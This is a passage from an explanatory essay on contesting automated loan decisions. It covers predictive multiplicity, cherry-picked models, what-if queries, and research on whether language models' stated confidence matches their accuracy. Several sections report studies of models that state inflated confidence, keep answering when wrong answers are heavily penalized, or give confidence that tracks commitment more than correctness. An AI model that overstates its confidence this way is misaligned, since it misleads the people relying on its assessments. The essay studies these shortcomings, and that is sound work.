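Freiesleben and colleagues argue that three kinds of evidence can justify reversing a decision: disagreement among equally good models, wrong data and overlooked evidence. Only the first is a form of uncertainty about the forecast itself.

Models that perform well overall can still disagree about particular people, as Barreñada and colleagues' tumour models did. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity when the models are equally good. Suppose the bank builds 20 equally good models, and 13 reject Ana while 7 approve her. If those proportions hold for all the models the bank's procedure could have produced, a short proof gives a lower limit on the chance of error.

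1. Given the facts in Ana's file and the bank's threshold, the evidence supports either approving her or rejecting her.
2. If it supports approving her, every model that rejects her is wrong. A model drawn at random is then wrong with a probability of 65 percent.
3. If it supports rejecting her, every model that approves her is wrong. A model drawn at random is then wrong with a probability of 35 percent.
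4. Nobody knows which of these is true, but the probability of a wrong decision is at least 35 percent either way.

If a share q of the possible models would reject her, the probability that a randomly chosen one misjudges the evidence is at least the smaller of q and 1 − q.

Twenty models are a small sample, so a split of 13 to 7 is compatible with anything from about 15 to 59 percent of the possible models approving Ana. The estimated limit also tends to be too low. If the possible models were evenly divided, the true limit would be 50 percent, but samples of 20 would give 41 percent on average, because a sample rarely splits exactly in half and any imbalance puts the smaller side below 50 percent.

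### How to read the 35 percent

The chance that Ana's rejection was a mistake may be lower than 35 percent, because the proof's minimum applies to a model drawn at random before anyone has seen its answer, and the bank's model has already rejected her. Suppose that among many applicants with a 13 to 7 split, the evidence supports rejection for 80 percent. A random model is then wrong for 41 percent of them, which is consistent with the proof, but only 20 percent of its rejections are wrong, compared with 80 percent of its approvals.

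The limit also takes no account of which side the bank's model is on.

| Models that reject Ana | Models that approve Ana | Lower limit on the chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0% |
| 13 | 7 | 35% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 2 | 18 | 10% |

If 18 models approve Ana and the bank happens to use one of the two that don't, she has a far better case than with a 13 to 7 split, but the limit is lower. The limit also can't exceed 50 percent, so it can never show that a rejection is more likely to be wrong than right. It is therefore weaker evidence for reversing a decision than Freiesleben and colleagues suggest, though it seems ample for starting a review. Ana would do better to ask how many models approved her and how many rejected her.

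She should ask for the 20 forecasts too. The split could be 13 to 7 because some models put her risk at 21 percent and the others at 19. The bank would then gain or lose an average of only €50 by lending to her, so it could give her the benefit of the doubt at almost no cost. But the forecasts could also range from 5 to 60 percent. The bank would then gain €750 on average or lose €2,000, depending on which forecast was right, so it would have good reason to find out more about her before deciding.

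The bank may also reply that it didn't pick its model at random but chose it because, for example, it is easier to explain or makes similar errors for men and women. Freiesleben and colleagues allow for this, since their argument doesn't apply if the decision-maker has good reason to think its own model is better.

### Who chooses the models

People with a stake in the result could exploit this disagreement. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, tested how easily someone could find a model that performs well but reverses a chosen decision. They trained thousands of ordinary models on four public datasets and kept those whose squared error was at most 1 percent higher than that of a model chosen in good faith. For 13 percent of applicants for home-equity credit, 38 percent of criminal defendants and 49 percent of applicants at a German bank, at least one of these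 models reversed the decision. When the models also had to do well on other measures, including calibration and equal treatment of groups, the figures fell to 9, 23 and 35 percent. When the researchers instead edited a model's internal numbers directly, targeting one person at a time, they could reverse the decision for all but one person in the data they used for checking, with almost no change in the model's overall performance.

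Ana would therefore prove little by producing a model that approves her, as would the bank by answering with one that rejects her. Someone can try hundreds of ordinary models and disclose only the most convenient one. An auditor who inspects both the code and the data might not notice, because the disclosed model really does come from them.

Roth and colleagues' procedure for making rival forecasters agree offers only partial protection. Chou and colleagues found that, on the data about defendants, both corrected models ended up with the cherry-picked model's decision in 31 percent of cases, compared with 7.5 percent with a randomly picked rival. Part of this gap arises because a random rival often agrees with the original model from the start.

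Counting many models is safer than producing one only if nobody has tailored the set to the case. Freiesleben and colleagues say that the models should be a random sample of plausible ones, chosen without regard to the person's file. For a one-off analysis, such as expert evidence in court, Chou and colleagues recommend that analysts commit in advance to a plan for choosing the model. This is harder for a bank that keeps updating its system, so they suggest that it keep dated versions. Otherwise the bank could defend Ana's rejection with a model built after it rejected her.

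Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, give reasons to doubt an objection banks may raise, that building dozens of models for appeals costs too much. They measure conflict about a person by the share of models that reach the less common decision, which for Ana is 0.35. On records of criminal defendants, 500 models revealed some conflict about 48 percent of people, compared with 52 percent for the more than two million comparable models found by an exhaustive search. The bank could also reuse one stored set of models for every applicant, including those it rejects, because the measure doesn't require knowing whether the person would have repaid.

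The models have to differ in more than their settings. When Frohnapfel and colleagues changed only the settings and trained every model on the same data, the models' predictions agreed too often, even about simulated cases whose outcomes were no more predictable than a coin toss. Training each model on a different random sample of the records solved most of the problem. A bank that wanted to look reliable could therefore train all its models on the same data. But in some experiments, the researchers counted a model as comparable if its accuracy was within ten percentage points of the best, and a bank could fairly object that such models are not equally good.

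Similarly accurate models do not always disagree widely. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending. From the records of about 17,500 releases, they built a set of similarly accurate models, which agreed about individuals much more than in the theoretical worst case. A more varied set might agree less, because these models were all of one simple type that adds up whole-number points, and none could raise a prisoner's estimated risk in response to progress in rehabilitation.

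Singh and Castillo suggest resolving any remaining conflict by giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the models assigns. Under this policy Ana would get her loan, since seven models put her risk below 20 percent. The policy is simple and gives the person the benefit of the doubt. But how lenient it is depends on the number of models, because each model the bank added could only lower people's risks. The bank would in effect be relaxing its threshold without saying by how much.

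Unanimous models can all be wrong. If all 20 reject Ana, the proof gives a lower limit of zero, which rules out nothing. Suppose they were all trained on loans made during a recession, when 24 percent of people with files like hers defaulted, and the rate has since fallen to 18 percent. They might all then estimate her risk at about 24 percent and reject her, and all would be misjudging the evidence. Frohnapfel and colleagues also warn that a lack of conflict between models may only mean that the set was too narrow.

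### Wrong data and overlooked evidence

Models will also agree on a wrong answer if they all work from the same wrong facts, so the proof has to assume that the file is accurate. If the bank's file on Ana includes a missed payment by someone else with the same name, all 20 models may count it against her.

A factual error is the easiest kind to contest. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that if a person proves the correct facts, and the bank's model approves them on those facts, the bank can defend the rejection only by casting doubt on its own model. Ben's appeal, which looked hopeless at 60 percent, would be straightforward.

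But the person first has to find the error. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has overstated her debts relative to her income. An explanation would help her if it happened to include the debt-to-income ratio below which she would have qualified, since she could work out that hers is already lower. But it might just as well be about something else. Huang and Grote think it would be much simpler to show applicants their files and ask whether everything is correct.

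Even when the file is accurate, the system may also leave out something important, such as Ana's nine years in the same flat. Freiesleben and colleagues think people should be able to submit such evidence because beliefs should take account of everything known. In support, they prove that using more evidence never increases the expected number of decisions that misjudge the outcome, provided forecasts are as good as the evidence allows.

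The proof works for a threshold of 50 percent, but not for the bank's. Suppose that 100 applicants each have an 18 percent risk of default. The bank lends to all of them, 18 default, and it earns €10,000. The bank then learns that 50 of them have a 10 percent risk and the other 50 a 26 percent risk, so it lends only to the safer 50. Five of those default, and 37 of the people it rejects would have repaid. It misjudges 42 outcomes instead of 18, but it earns €25,000. More evidence lets a decision-maker do better by its own measure of costs, which is a good reason for the bank to listen to Ana, but this doesn't mean that fewer people will lose loans they would have repaid.

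Giving the bank one fact can also lead it to ask for others. If Ana mentions her tenancy, the bank may ask about her new job, which would count against her. For many facts the bank won't have figures, so the person has to explain why they matter. Huang and Grote give the example of Yaojun, whom a hospital's model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets tend to be low in iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood condition that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the usual reasoning doesn't apply to him. To argue this, he has to know how diet, iron and fatigue are connected, and realise that the model may be relying on that connection. Freiesleben and colleagues concede that answering every such submission could be expensive, but reply that if an institution can't afford to support challenges, perhaps it shouldn't automate the decision.

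### Repeated what-if queries

Usually, any one of many changes would have reversed a decision, so an institution that gives only one explanation can choose one that is harmless to itself. It might tell a rejected job applicant that a PhD would have made the difference, which could be true but is useless for an appeal. Huang and Grote therefore propose that people should be able to ask the system a limited number of their own what-if questions.

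One of their examples is Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder and whose case led to a lawsuit over personality tests in hiring for low-skill service jobs. With such a system, an applicant in Behm's position could check whether a better test result would have led to an interview. He would still have to show that his condition explained the result and did not affect how well he did the work. Behm had past job reports that could help him show this, but another applicant with the same result might not.

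Ana could ask what her risk would be without the missed payment, or if she were a man. If she asked about a longer or shorter tenancy, the figure would stay at 24 percent, because the system doesn't use that information. She might wrongly conclude that her tenancy is irrelevant to whether she will repay. Her queries also wouldn't show whether an equally good model would have approved her. What-if queries are useful for finding wrong data and improper reasons, but she would need other information to discover overlooked evidence or disagreement among models.

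The number of queries matters because each answer reveals something about the model. With enough answers, a competitor might reconstruct it, or someone might infer private information about other people. Methods that protect privacy work only if queries are limited. But a thorough check for discrimination can take many queries, because it has to test combinations of characteristics. Huang and Grote describe a model that would not have given an applicant an interview if she were white, or if she were a man, but would have if she were a white man. Even if each characteristic has only one alternative, five characteristics give 31 combinations to test.

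They suggest that case workers who know the system, the law and earlier appeals could help people use their queries well. This would add to the cost, and they leave open how much is tolerable.

People who know how a model works can also game it by adjusting their applications. Huang and Grote note that already privileged people are better placed to do this, so openness could increase inequality. The danger seems smaller in an appeal than in a new application, because a what-if query changes nothing in Ana's file and the bank can ask for proof before it corrects anything. Telling her how 20 models split would also reveal much less about how they work than letting her query one of them freely.

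### What affected people ask about

These proposals assume that people want such information. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, interviewed 24 people in Austria who knew little about AI, including job-seekers, job counsellors, retirees and care workers. Each person considered either a tool that predicts job-seekers' chances of finding work or a wristband that monitors older people and detects falls. They could ask the interviewer anything for 15 minutes, then for another 15 minutes with a list of suggested questions, before voting on whether to adopt the system.

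Participants asked nearly 400 questions. Many were about why an institution wanted the system, how people would use it and, for the employment tool, which personal details it took into account. They asked 21 questions about errors and 23 about the system's limitations, including some before they had seen the list. Only seven questions were about how reliable the predictions were, all asked after participants had seen the list. One counsellor asked what options there were for correcting the system. A job-seeker said, "If I'm analyzed, I would like to have the results," and asked about a right of appeal.

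Nobody in the study was contesting a decision, and people who had just been refused a loan might well ask different questions. The results still suggest that people think of mistakes on their own but rarely ask how reliable a prediction is. If the bank revealed its threshold or the split among its models only on request, few applicants might learn of them.

Earlier research drew mainly on the views of institutions. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed 65 responses to a proposed Australian framework for AI ethics, most of them from businesses and academics. Respondents disagreed about what contestability is, but agreed that it should protect individuals and that the process should resemble the one for challenging a human decision. An appeal against a loan officer's decision usually starts with the officer's reasons, whereas Ana would start with a percentage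 and need at least the threshold and her file to go further.

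## Whether language models' stated confidence matches how often they are right

Suppose the bank replaces its scoring software with a language model, and the model writes that Ana has a 24 percent risk of default. The arguments for calibration, abstention and contestation all depend on this figure being informative. The objection that a probability describes a group and not a person doesn't depend on that, because it would apply even if the figure were perfectly calibrated.

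### Three ways to get a number

The simplest way to get a language model's confidence is to ask for it. A bank, for example, can add a line to its request such as "How likely is this applicant to default, from 0 to 100 percent?" The model answers with a number, called its verbalized confidence. This works with any language model.

The bank could instead read the probabilities that the model computes as it writes. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Suppose the bank asks the model whether Ana will default, with A for yes and B for no. If the model gives A a probability of 0.18 and B a probability of 0.57, with the rest spread over other tokens, the bank can rescale the two to get a probability of default of 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.57) = 24 percent. For a longer answer, the bank would multiply the probabilities of all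 the tokens and usually correct for length, since a long answer would otherwise look less certain than a short one (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*). Many commercial developers don't give customers access to these probabilities.

Repeated sampling measures a model's confidence using only its answers. A language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so the bank can ask ten times and count the replies. If seven of the ten are "will repay", the model's confidence in that answer is 70 percent. But ten replies cost about ten times as much as one.

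These methods can give quite different figures. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) applied token probabilities, repeated sampling and a measure that draws on a model's internal states to the same written reasoning. On very hard expert questions, the model QwQ-32B's average confidence in its reasoning steps was 0.61 by token probabilities, 0.70 by sampling and 0.82 by the internal measure. The model got 11 percent of the final answers right, but these figures don't measure overconfidence, because confidence in a step is not a forecast that the final answer is right. A vendor who reports "the model's confidence" should at least disclose which method produced it.

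A model's stated confidence can also become less reliable when someone argues with it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked small open models factual questions and then sent messages meant to talk them out of their answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on one set of trivia questions, the calibration error rose from 22 to 42 points for verbalized confidence and from 6 to 26 points for token probabilities. These models are far weaker than any a bank would now buy, but a loan officer who disputes a model's first assessment should not assume that its second confidence figure is as reliable as the first.

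### The Brier score on two answers

Researchers often grade stated confidence with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Roth and colleagues' procedure reduces this same error for rival forecasters.

| Stated confidence | Result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
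| 90% | Right | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| 80% | Wrong | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 |
| | Average | 0.325 |

A model that stated 50 percent for both answers would score 0.25, which is better than this model's score. If this model had stated 30 percent for the wrong answer instead of 80, it would have scored 0.05. Squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and it also gives a model the best expected score when it states the actual probability that an answer is right. If that probability is p and the model states c, the expected score is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which is lowest when c equals p.

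The Brier score mixes accuracy with calibration, so two perfectly calibrated models can have different scores. A model that is right 95 percent of the time and always states 95 percent scores about 0.05, while one that is right 60 percent of the time and always states 60 percent scores 0.24. Studies therefore often report calibration error separately, along with a measure of ranking called AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. In the table, the right answer has the higher confidence, so the ranking is perfect even though the Brier score is poor.

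### Overconfidence on questions with known answers

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They preregistered the study, committing to their main analyses before running them. Across six sets of questions, the models stated 88 percent confidence on average and were right 79 percent of the time.

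The gap between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy depended on how hard the questions were. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where their accuracy averaged 59 percent. On science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

To vary only the difficulty, Michael and colleagues told the models a person's sex and current age and asked them to guess the age at death. The models also stated how likely the guess was to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the correct probabilities came from US life tables. For a margin of one year, the models stated 34 percent on average when the correct figure was just under 10. For a margin of 20 years, they stated 81 percent when it was 92. Their confidence rose as the margin widened, but by less than it should have.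 Psychologists have found the same pattern in people since the 1970s, and any noisy signal of accuracy would tend to produce it.

Five of the 11 were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. They did much better on the life-expectancy task, stating 53.5 percent on average when the correct figure was 54.2 percent. The other six stated 66.5 percent on average when the correct figure was 52.8 percent.

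ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 200 multiple-choice questions that they kept private so that no model could have trained on them. Some questions called for arithmetic or for imagining how objects move. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something the model had no way of knowing, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. A model that guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25 percent would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 did worse than that.

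ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate, at 82.7 percent, and they name Claude Opus 4.6 as the best calibrated. But both had a Brier score of 0.103, so on this measure they tied. The tie still suggests that Opus's confidence figures were more informative, because the score rewards accuracy too and Opus had more wrong answers to flag. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105 with an accuracy of 70.5 percent.

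Larger models generally scored better than smaller ones from the same generation, but newer models did not always score better than older ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, had the worst score (0.367), even though it is newer than the Gemini 2.5 models tested.

Since both studies, OpenAI has replaced its tested models with GPT-5.6 and then GPT-6, and Anthropic has replaced its own with the Fable series. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 on work that resembles reading a loan file. Each model answered 41 questions about invented financial documents three times. When they had only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave every answer at least 90 percent confidence, with an average of 98.5, and got 83 percent right. Fable 5 was close to calibrated at the top of the scale. It gave 97 answers a confidence of 90 percent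 or more, with an average of 94.5, and 95 percent of them were right. It gave another 20 answers a confidence of 80 to 89 percent, but only 65 percent of those were right.

Sánchez, who works for the company Toryx, found that the automatic marking had rejected some correct answers because of their wording, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million", so the true overconfidence is probably smaller than these figures suggest. But GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence was almost the same for every answer, so it would have been nearly useless to a loan officer deciding which ones to check.

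On research problems, one model's stated confidence was far higher than its success rate. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least an even chance of solving (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*). It then stated its chance of solving each one. After the researchers removed problems that someone had already solved or that had no clear true-or-false answer, 87 remained. The model's average forecast was 62 percent, but it solved nine, or 10 percent. The study's design makes overconfidence more likely, because any list of problems that a model rates as solvable will include many whose difficulty it has underestimated.

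The forecasts still helped to pick out the problems the model could solve, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved four of the 17 problems with a forecast of at least 75 percent, compared with five of the other 70. That is useful to a mathematician choosing what to try first, but a bank with a fixed threshold of 20 percent needs accurate forecasts, or enough outcomes to correct them.

### Whether models act on their confidence

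If a model's stated confidence reflects real doubt, the model should decline to answer when its confidence is low and mistakes are heavily penalized. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, January 2026) tested this by offering models one point for a right answer, nothing for declining, and a loss of λ points for a wrong answer. Answering with confidence c has an expected score of c − (1 − c)λ, so a model should answer only if c is at least λ / (1 + λ). That threshold is about 91 percent for a ten-point penalty and about 99 percent for a 100-point penalty.

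The models kept answering almost every question, even when the penalty for a wrong answer was highest. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference. Their stated confidence did not change with the penalty, as it should not, because the penalty does not affect whether an answer is right.

The researchers then applied the rule themselves, using each model's stated confidence to decide which answers to keep. On the hardest test, a collection of expert questions called HLE, this improved the scores of all ten models at high penalties. But every model still scored below zero, which is worse than declining every question. The scores stayed negative because the stated confidence was so inflated, with calibration errors from 47 to 85 points. A bank that wants a language model to pass difficult cases to a human should therefore correct the model's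 confidence figures first, then apply the cut-off in its own software.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, studied what a model's stated confidence measures. A model answered a question and rated its confidence. In a separate step, it saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". If stated confidence were just an estimate of whether the answer is right, it should predict this choice only about as well as it predicts correctness.

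Kumaran, who works at Google DeepMind, first tested four models that answer without extended reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for the percentages the models wrote. The written percentages were typically much better at predicting which answers a model would stand by than which were correct, with a median AUROC difference of 0.20. For token probabilities, the median difference was only 0.02. The stated confidence of four reasoning models also predicted which answers they would stand by better than which were correct.

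A simpler explanation is possible. If a model withholds every answer whose confidence falls below some level, its confidence will predict whether it withholds an answer better than whether the answer is correct, even if that confidence reflects only evidence about correctness. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model withheld an answer, but was close to useless for predicting whether the answer was correct. Token probabilities are an imperfect measure of the evidence behind an answer, so this result alone doesn't rule out the simpler explanation. But Kumaran also found a pattern of internal activity in Gemma 4 that was related to its stated confidence, and altering that pattern changed how often the model withheld its answers.

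The models in this experiment withheld between 6 and 83 percent of their answers, depending on the model and the questions, while those in the penalty experiment withheld almost none. The experiments used different models and instructions, so it is hard to be sure why. Models may decline more readily when they review a finished answer in a separate step, which a bank could easily arrange. For Ana, Kumaran's result means that a low confidence figure may mainly show that the model would readily abandon its assessment. That is a reason to look at her application again, but it is weaker evidence of a mistake than it seems.

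### Forecasts about people

Most of these tests use questions that have a right answer, so a model that knew everything would state 100 percent confidence each time. Whether Ana repays also depends on chance. A model can be good at estimating the limits of its own knowledge but bad at estimating chance, or the reverse.

The difference affects which method the bank should use. Suppose a model has correctly learned that 76 of every 100 applicants like Ana repay. If the bank asks it ten times whether she will repay, it may well answer yes every time, because repayment is the more likely outcome. Repeated sampling would then give 100 percent confidence, even though the model has learned the correct rate. The bank would have to ask for the probability of default instead.

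The life-expectancy task resembles a forecast about a person, and the reasoning models did it well. But governments publish the answers in tables that the models may have seen in training. The models could not have learned the default rate for applicants with nine-year tenancies and new jobs this way, because nobody publishes it.

In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) ran an early large test using US census data about real people. They gave 17 language models ten facts about each person, such as age and occupation, and asked whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. They got probabilities both from the tokens for a multiple-choice answer and by asking the models for a number. For comparison, they trained two ordinary statistical models, logistic regression and XGBoost, on data about 1.5 million other people.

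| Forecaster | Source of the number | Calibration error in points | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Token probabilities | 24 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o mini | Written number | 5 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 70B (instruction-tuned) | Token probabilities | 27 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3 70B (instruction-tuned) | Written number | 25 | 0.23 | 0.84 |
| Logistic regression | Trained on census data | 3 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
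| XGBoost | Trained on census data | Under 1 | 0.13 | 0.90 |

About 37 percent of the people earned more than $50,000, so a forecaster who gave everyone a 37 percent chance would have a Brier score of about 0.23. GPT-4o mini's token probabilities scored slightly worse than this, even though they ranked people well. Models trained to follow instructions tended to give multiple-choice probabilities near 0 or 1, however uncertain the outcome was. Asking the models to state a number usually brought the probabilities closer to the real rates but made the ranking slightly worse. This fits with Kumaran's finding that token probabilities are better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

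The errors also differed by race. Mixtral 8x22B gave black people scores 17 points lower on average than Asian people with the same real chance of a high income, and Yi 34B gave them scores 13 points lower. Other models showed smaller gaps, and some showed the opposite bias. If a lender had used such scores to judge who could afford a loan, two equally good applicants could have received different decisions.

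These models are now old, so the table may not describe current ones. But it shows why a bank with plenty of repayment records might prefer an ordinary statistical model for the facts on a form. A language model's advantage is that it can also use material that doesn't fit the form, such as a letter from Ana's landlord.

In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) widened the test to 316 prediction tasks from 31 datasets, in fields that included finance and medicine. They used four models of the GPT-4o generation or older and took the risk scores from token probabilities. Calibration was poor, with a median error of 24 points for GPT-4o mini and 17 for Llama 3.1 8B. In many tasks the scores were consistently too high or consistently too low, which is relatively easy to correct once some outcomes are available.

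The scores were often still useful for deciding when to abstain, because predictions closer to 0 or 1 were more likely to be right. Across tasks, the AUROC for telling correct predictions from mistakes ranged from about 0.4, which is worse than chance, to almost 0.9, and it was highest where the model already predicted well. The scores are of limited use for this purpose in lending, because the hardest decisions at Ana's bank are near 20 percent, not 50.

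Ren and colleagues also found that a model's success on one task was a poor guide to its success on another, even within the same dataset. Differences between datasets accounted for only 19 percent of the variation in GPT-4o mini's AUROC, and differences between tasks on the same dataset accounted for the rest. A vendor who shows that a model can predict missed credit card payments has therefore shown little about whether it can predict defaults on a home loan. Models' ratings of their own skill at a task were also comparatively unreliable. The spread of a model's predictions, which a bank can check before it knows any outcomes, was more informative. A model that gives nearly everyone the same score is probably doing badly.

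Newer models don't seem to have overcome the problem when they judge people from limited evidence. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports a test in which six models tried to identify the answer written by a 17-year-old, a task somewhat like screening job applications. Fable 5's confidence was only slightly higher when it was right, with a correlation of 0.12. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence had no detectable relation to whether it was right, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly more confident when it was wrong. Average confidence was 62 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so an applicant's confidence score would have depended far more on which model the employer used than on whether the judgement was correct.

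### Training models to state better numbers

Some of the overconfidence comes from training. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions at first, but become less so when developers train them to follow instructions and produce replies that people rate highly. Many benchmarks also give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can't lower a model's score.

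Researchers have tried to reverse this by rewarding calibration directly. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, describe a method that gives a model the reward

R = z − (c − z)²,

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. The last part is the Brier score for a single answer. A right answer at 90 percent confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one at 90 percent earns −0.81. If the answer has a 60 percent chance of being right, stating 60 percent earns 0.36 on average and stating 100 percent earns only 0.20. The model can't gain by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, because that earns nothing, while an honest attempt with a chance p of success earns p² on average.

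When the researchers trained an open model, Qwen3-8B, with this reward, its calibration error fell, meaning its stated confidence was closer to its accuracy on average. But its AUROC did not improve, so it got no better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39 percent lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only about 10 percent lower.

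They trace this to the confidence figures the model gave before training. Qwen3-8B and two other open models almost always stated high confidence, and fewer than 5 percent of their replies gave a figure below 50 percent. This kind of training works by trial and error, so a model learns about a value only when it states it. Wang, Luo and colleagues prove that the push towards or away from any value is at most proportional to how often the model already uses it. A model that hardly ever states 30 percent will therefore be slow to learn when 30 percent is the right figure.

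Before reward-based training begins, Wang, Luo and colleagues teach the model to use the whole confidence scale. Suppose it solves a problem in 20 of 50 attempts, a success rate of 0.4. Each attempt gets a target confidence halfway between that rate and its own result, which is 0.7 for right answers and 0.2 for wrong ones. The average target is still 0.4, but the different targets train the model to distinguish its good attempts from its bad ones. The training set has equal numbers of examples at each confidence level. Across 16 benchmarks, they found that this step reduced calibration errors and improved the separation of right from wrong answers for all five reward-based methods tested, with similar accuracy.

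The results concern questions whose answers a program can check. Forecasts about borrowers would need a different source of targets. If a model makes 50 attempts to predict whether one borrower repaid, all 50 are checked against the same outcome, so its success rate doesn't measure how often such borrowers repay. A developer could still apply the Brier penalty to records of many different borrowers, but would again have no repayment records for rejected applicants.

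### What developers publish about uncertainty

Developers publish little that would help a bank choose a well-calibrated model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports for releases from nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The reports gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none included calibration. OpenAI published calibration results in its GPT-4 technical report but did not continue the practice. The review was meant as an illustration, so it may have missed isolated cases.

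OpenAI and Anthropic have published general norms for how their models should express confidence. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks a confident wrong answer as the worst outcome, below a hedged wrong answer and below no answer. It says a model should generally express uncertainty when this would or should influence what the user does. If a bank runs the model, the user is a loan officer, not Ana. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models says they should be calibrated and open about their confidence, and should not harm or deceive third parties on behalf of the people they work for. That gives a model a reason to take Ana's interests into account, but the bank still decides whether she sees the model's stated confidence.

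### The test a bank would need to run

No benchmark can establish whether a particular bank's 24 percent is right, because the answer depends on the model, the wording of the request, the applicants and the kind of loan. Ordinary risk models have the same limitation. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) describes a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. After correction, its calibration error was at most 1.5 points on patients from the database its developers had used. On patients from an outside database, its predictions were too extreme. The bank would have to measure calibration on its own applicants:

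1. It fixes the version of the model, the wording of the request and the way it obtains the number, and changes none of them during the test.
2. It records the model's figure for every applicant before anyone makes a decision.
3. It lends to a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise reject, so that they have outcomes too.
4. It waits for the loans to be repaid or to default, and compares the stated risks with the observed rates, above all near its threshold.
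5. It repeats the comparison for different groups, and against a simple statistical model that uses the same files.

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender, checked calibration by group. Reconstructed risk scores were calibrated for men but slightly overestimated the risk that women would default, and they tended to underestimate the risk for black borrowers.

The bank should be careful about letting a language model design the test. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 models to write code that uses past records to predict what would happen to people without an intervention, when some people in those records had received one. A patient who got extra care may have done well because of it, so the record can make that patient look safer than they would have been without it. With no hint about this problem, the five newest models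 accounted for it in 78 percent of their responses about employment, 23 percent about child welfare and 2 percent about healthcare. When the request specified what to predict, the necessary assumption and the method, the models got it right at least 99 percent of the time.

Ana's stated risk is 24 percent, four points above the threshold, so the bank needs to know the real default rate to within about four points. At a rate near 24 percent, the test takes about 440 loans to applicants with her score. If the model is right, each loan loses the bank €200 on average, and the test costs €88,000. If the real rate is 18 percent, the same loans earn the bank €44,000, and it learns that it has been turning away profitable customers.

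Time is a harder constraint, because a developer may replace a model several times before a three-year loan ends. If the bank keeps the original application files, it can run each new model on them and compare the model's figures with whether the borrowers repaid, provided the random sample covered the whole range of rejected applicants and not just those the old model put at 24 percent.

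## What people take a stated probability to mean

Suppose the model passes this test and the bank writes to Ana, "Your risk of default is 24 percent." The figure is accurate, but she may still misread it. She might think that she will miss 24 percent of her payments, that the bank would lose 24 percent of its money, or that she scored 24 out of 100. Most research on how people read such statements concerns weather, medicine and criminal courts, not lending.

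### A 30 percent chance of what?

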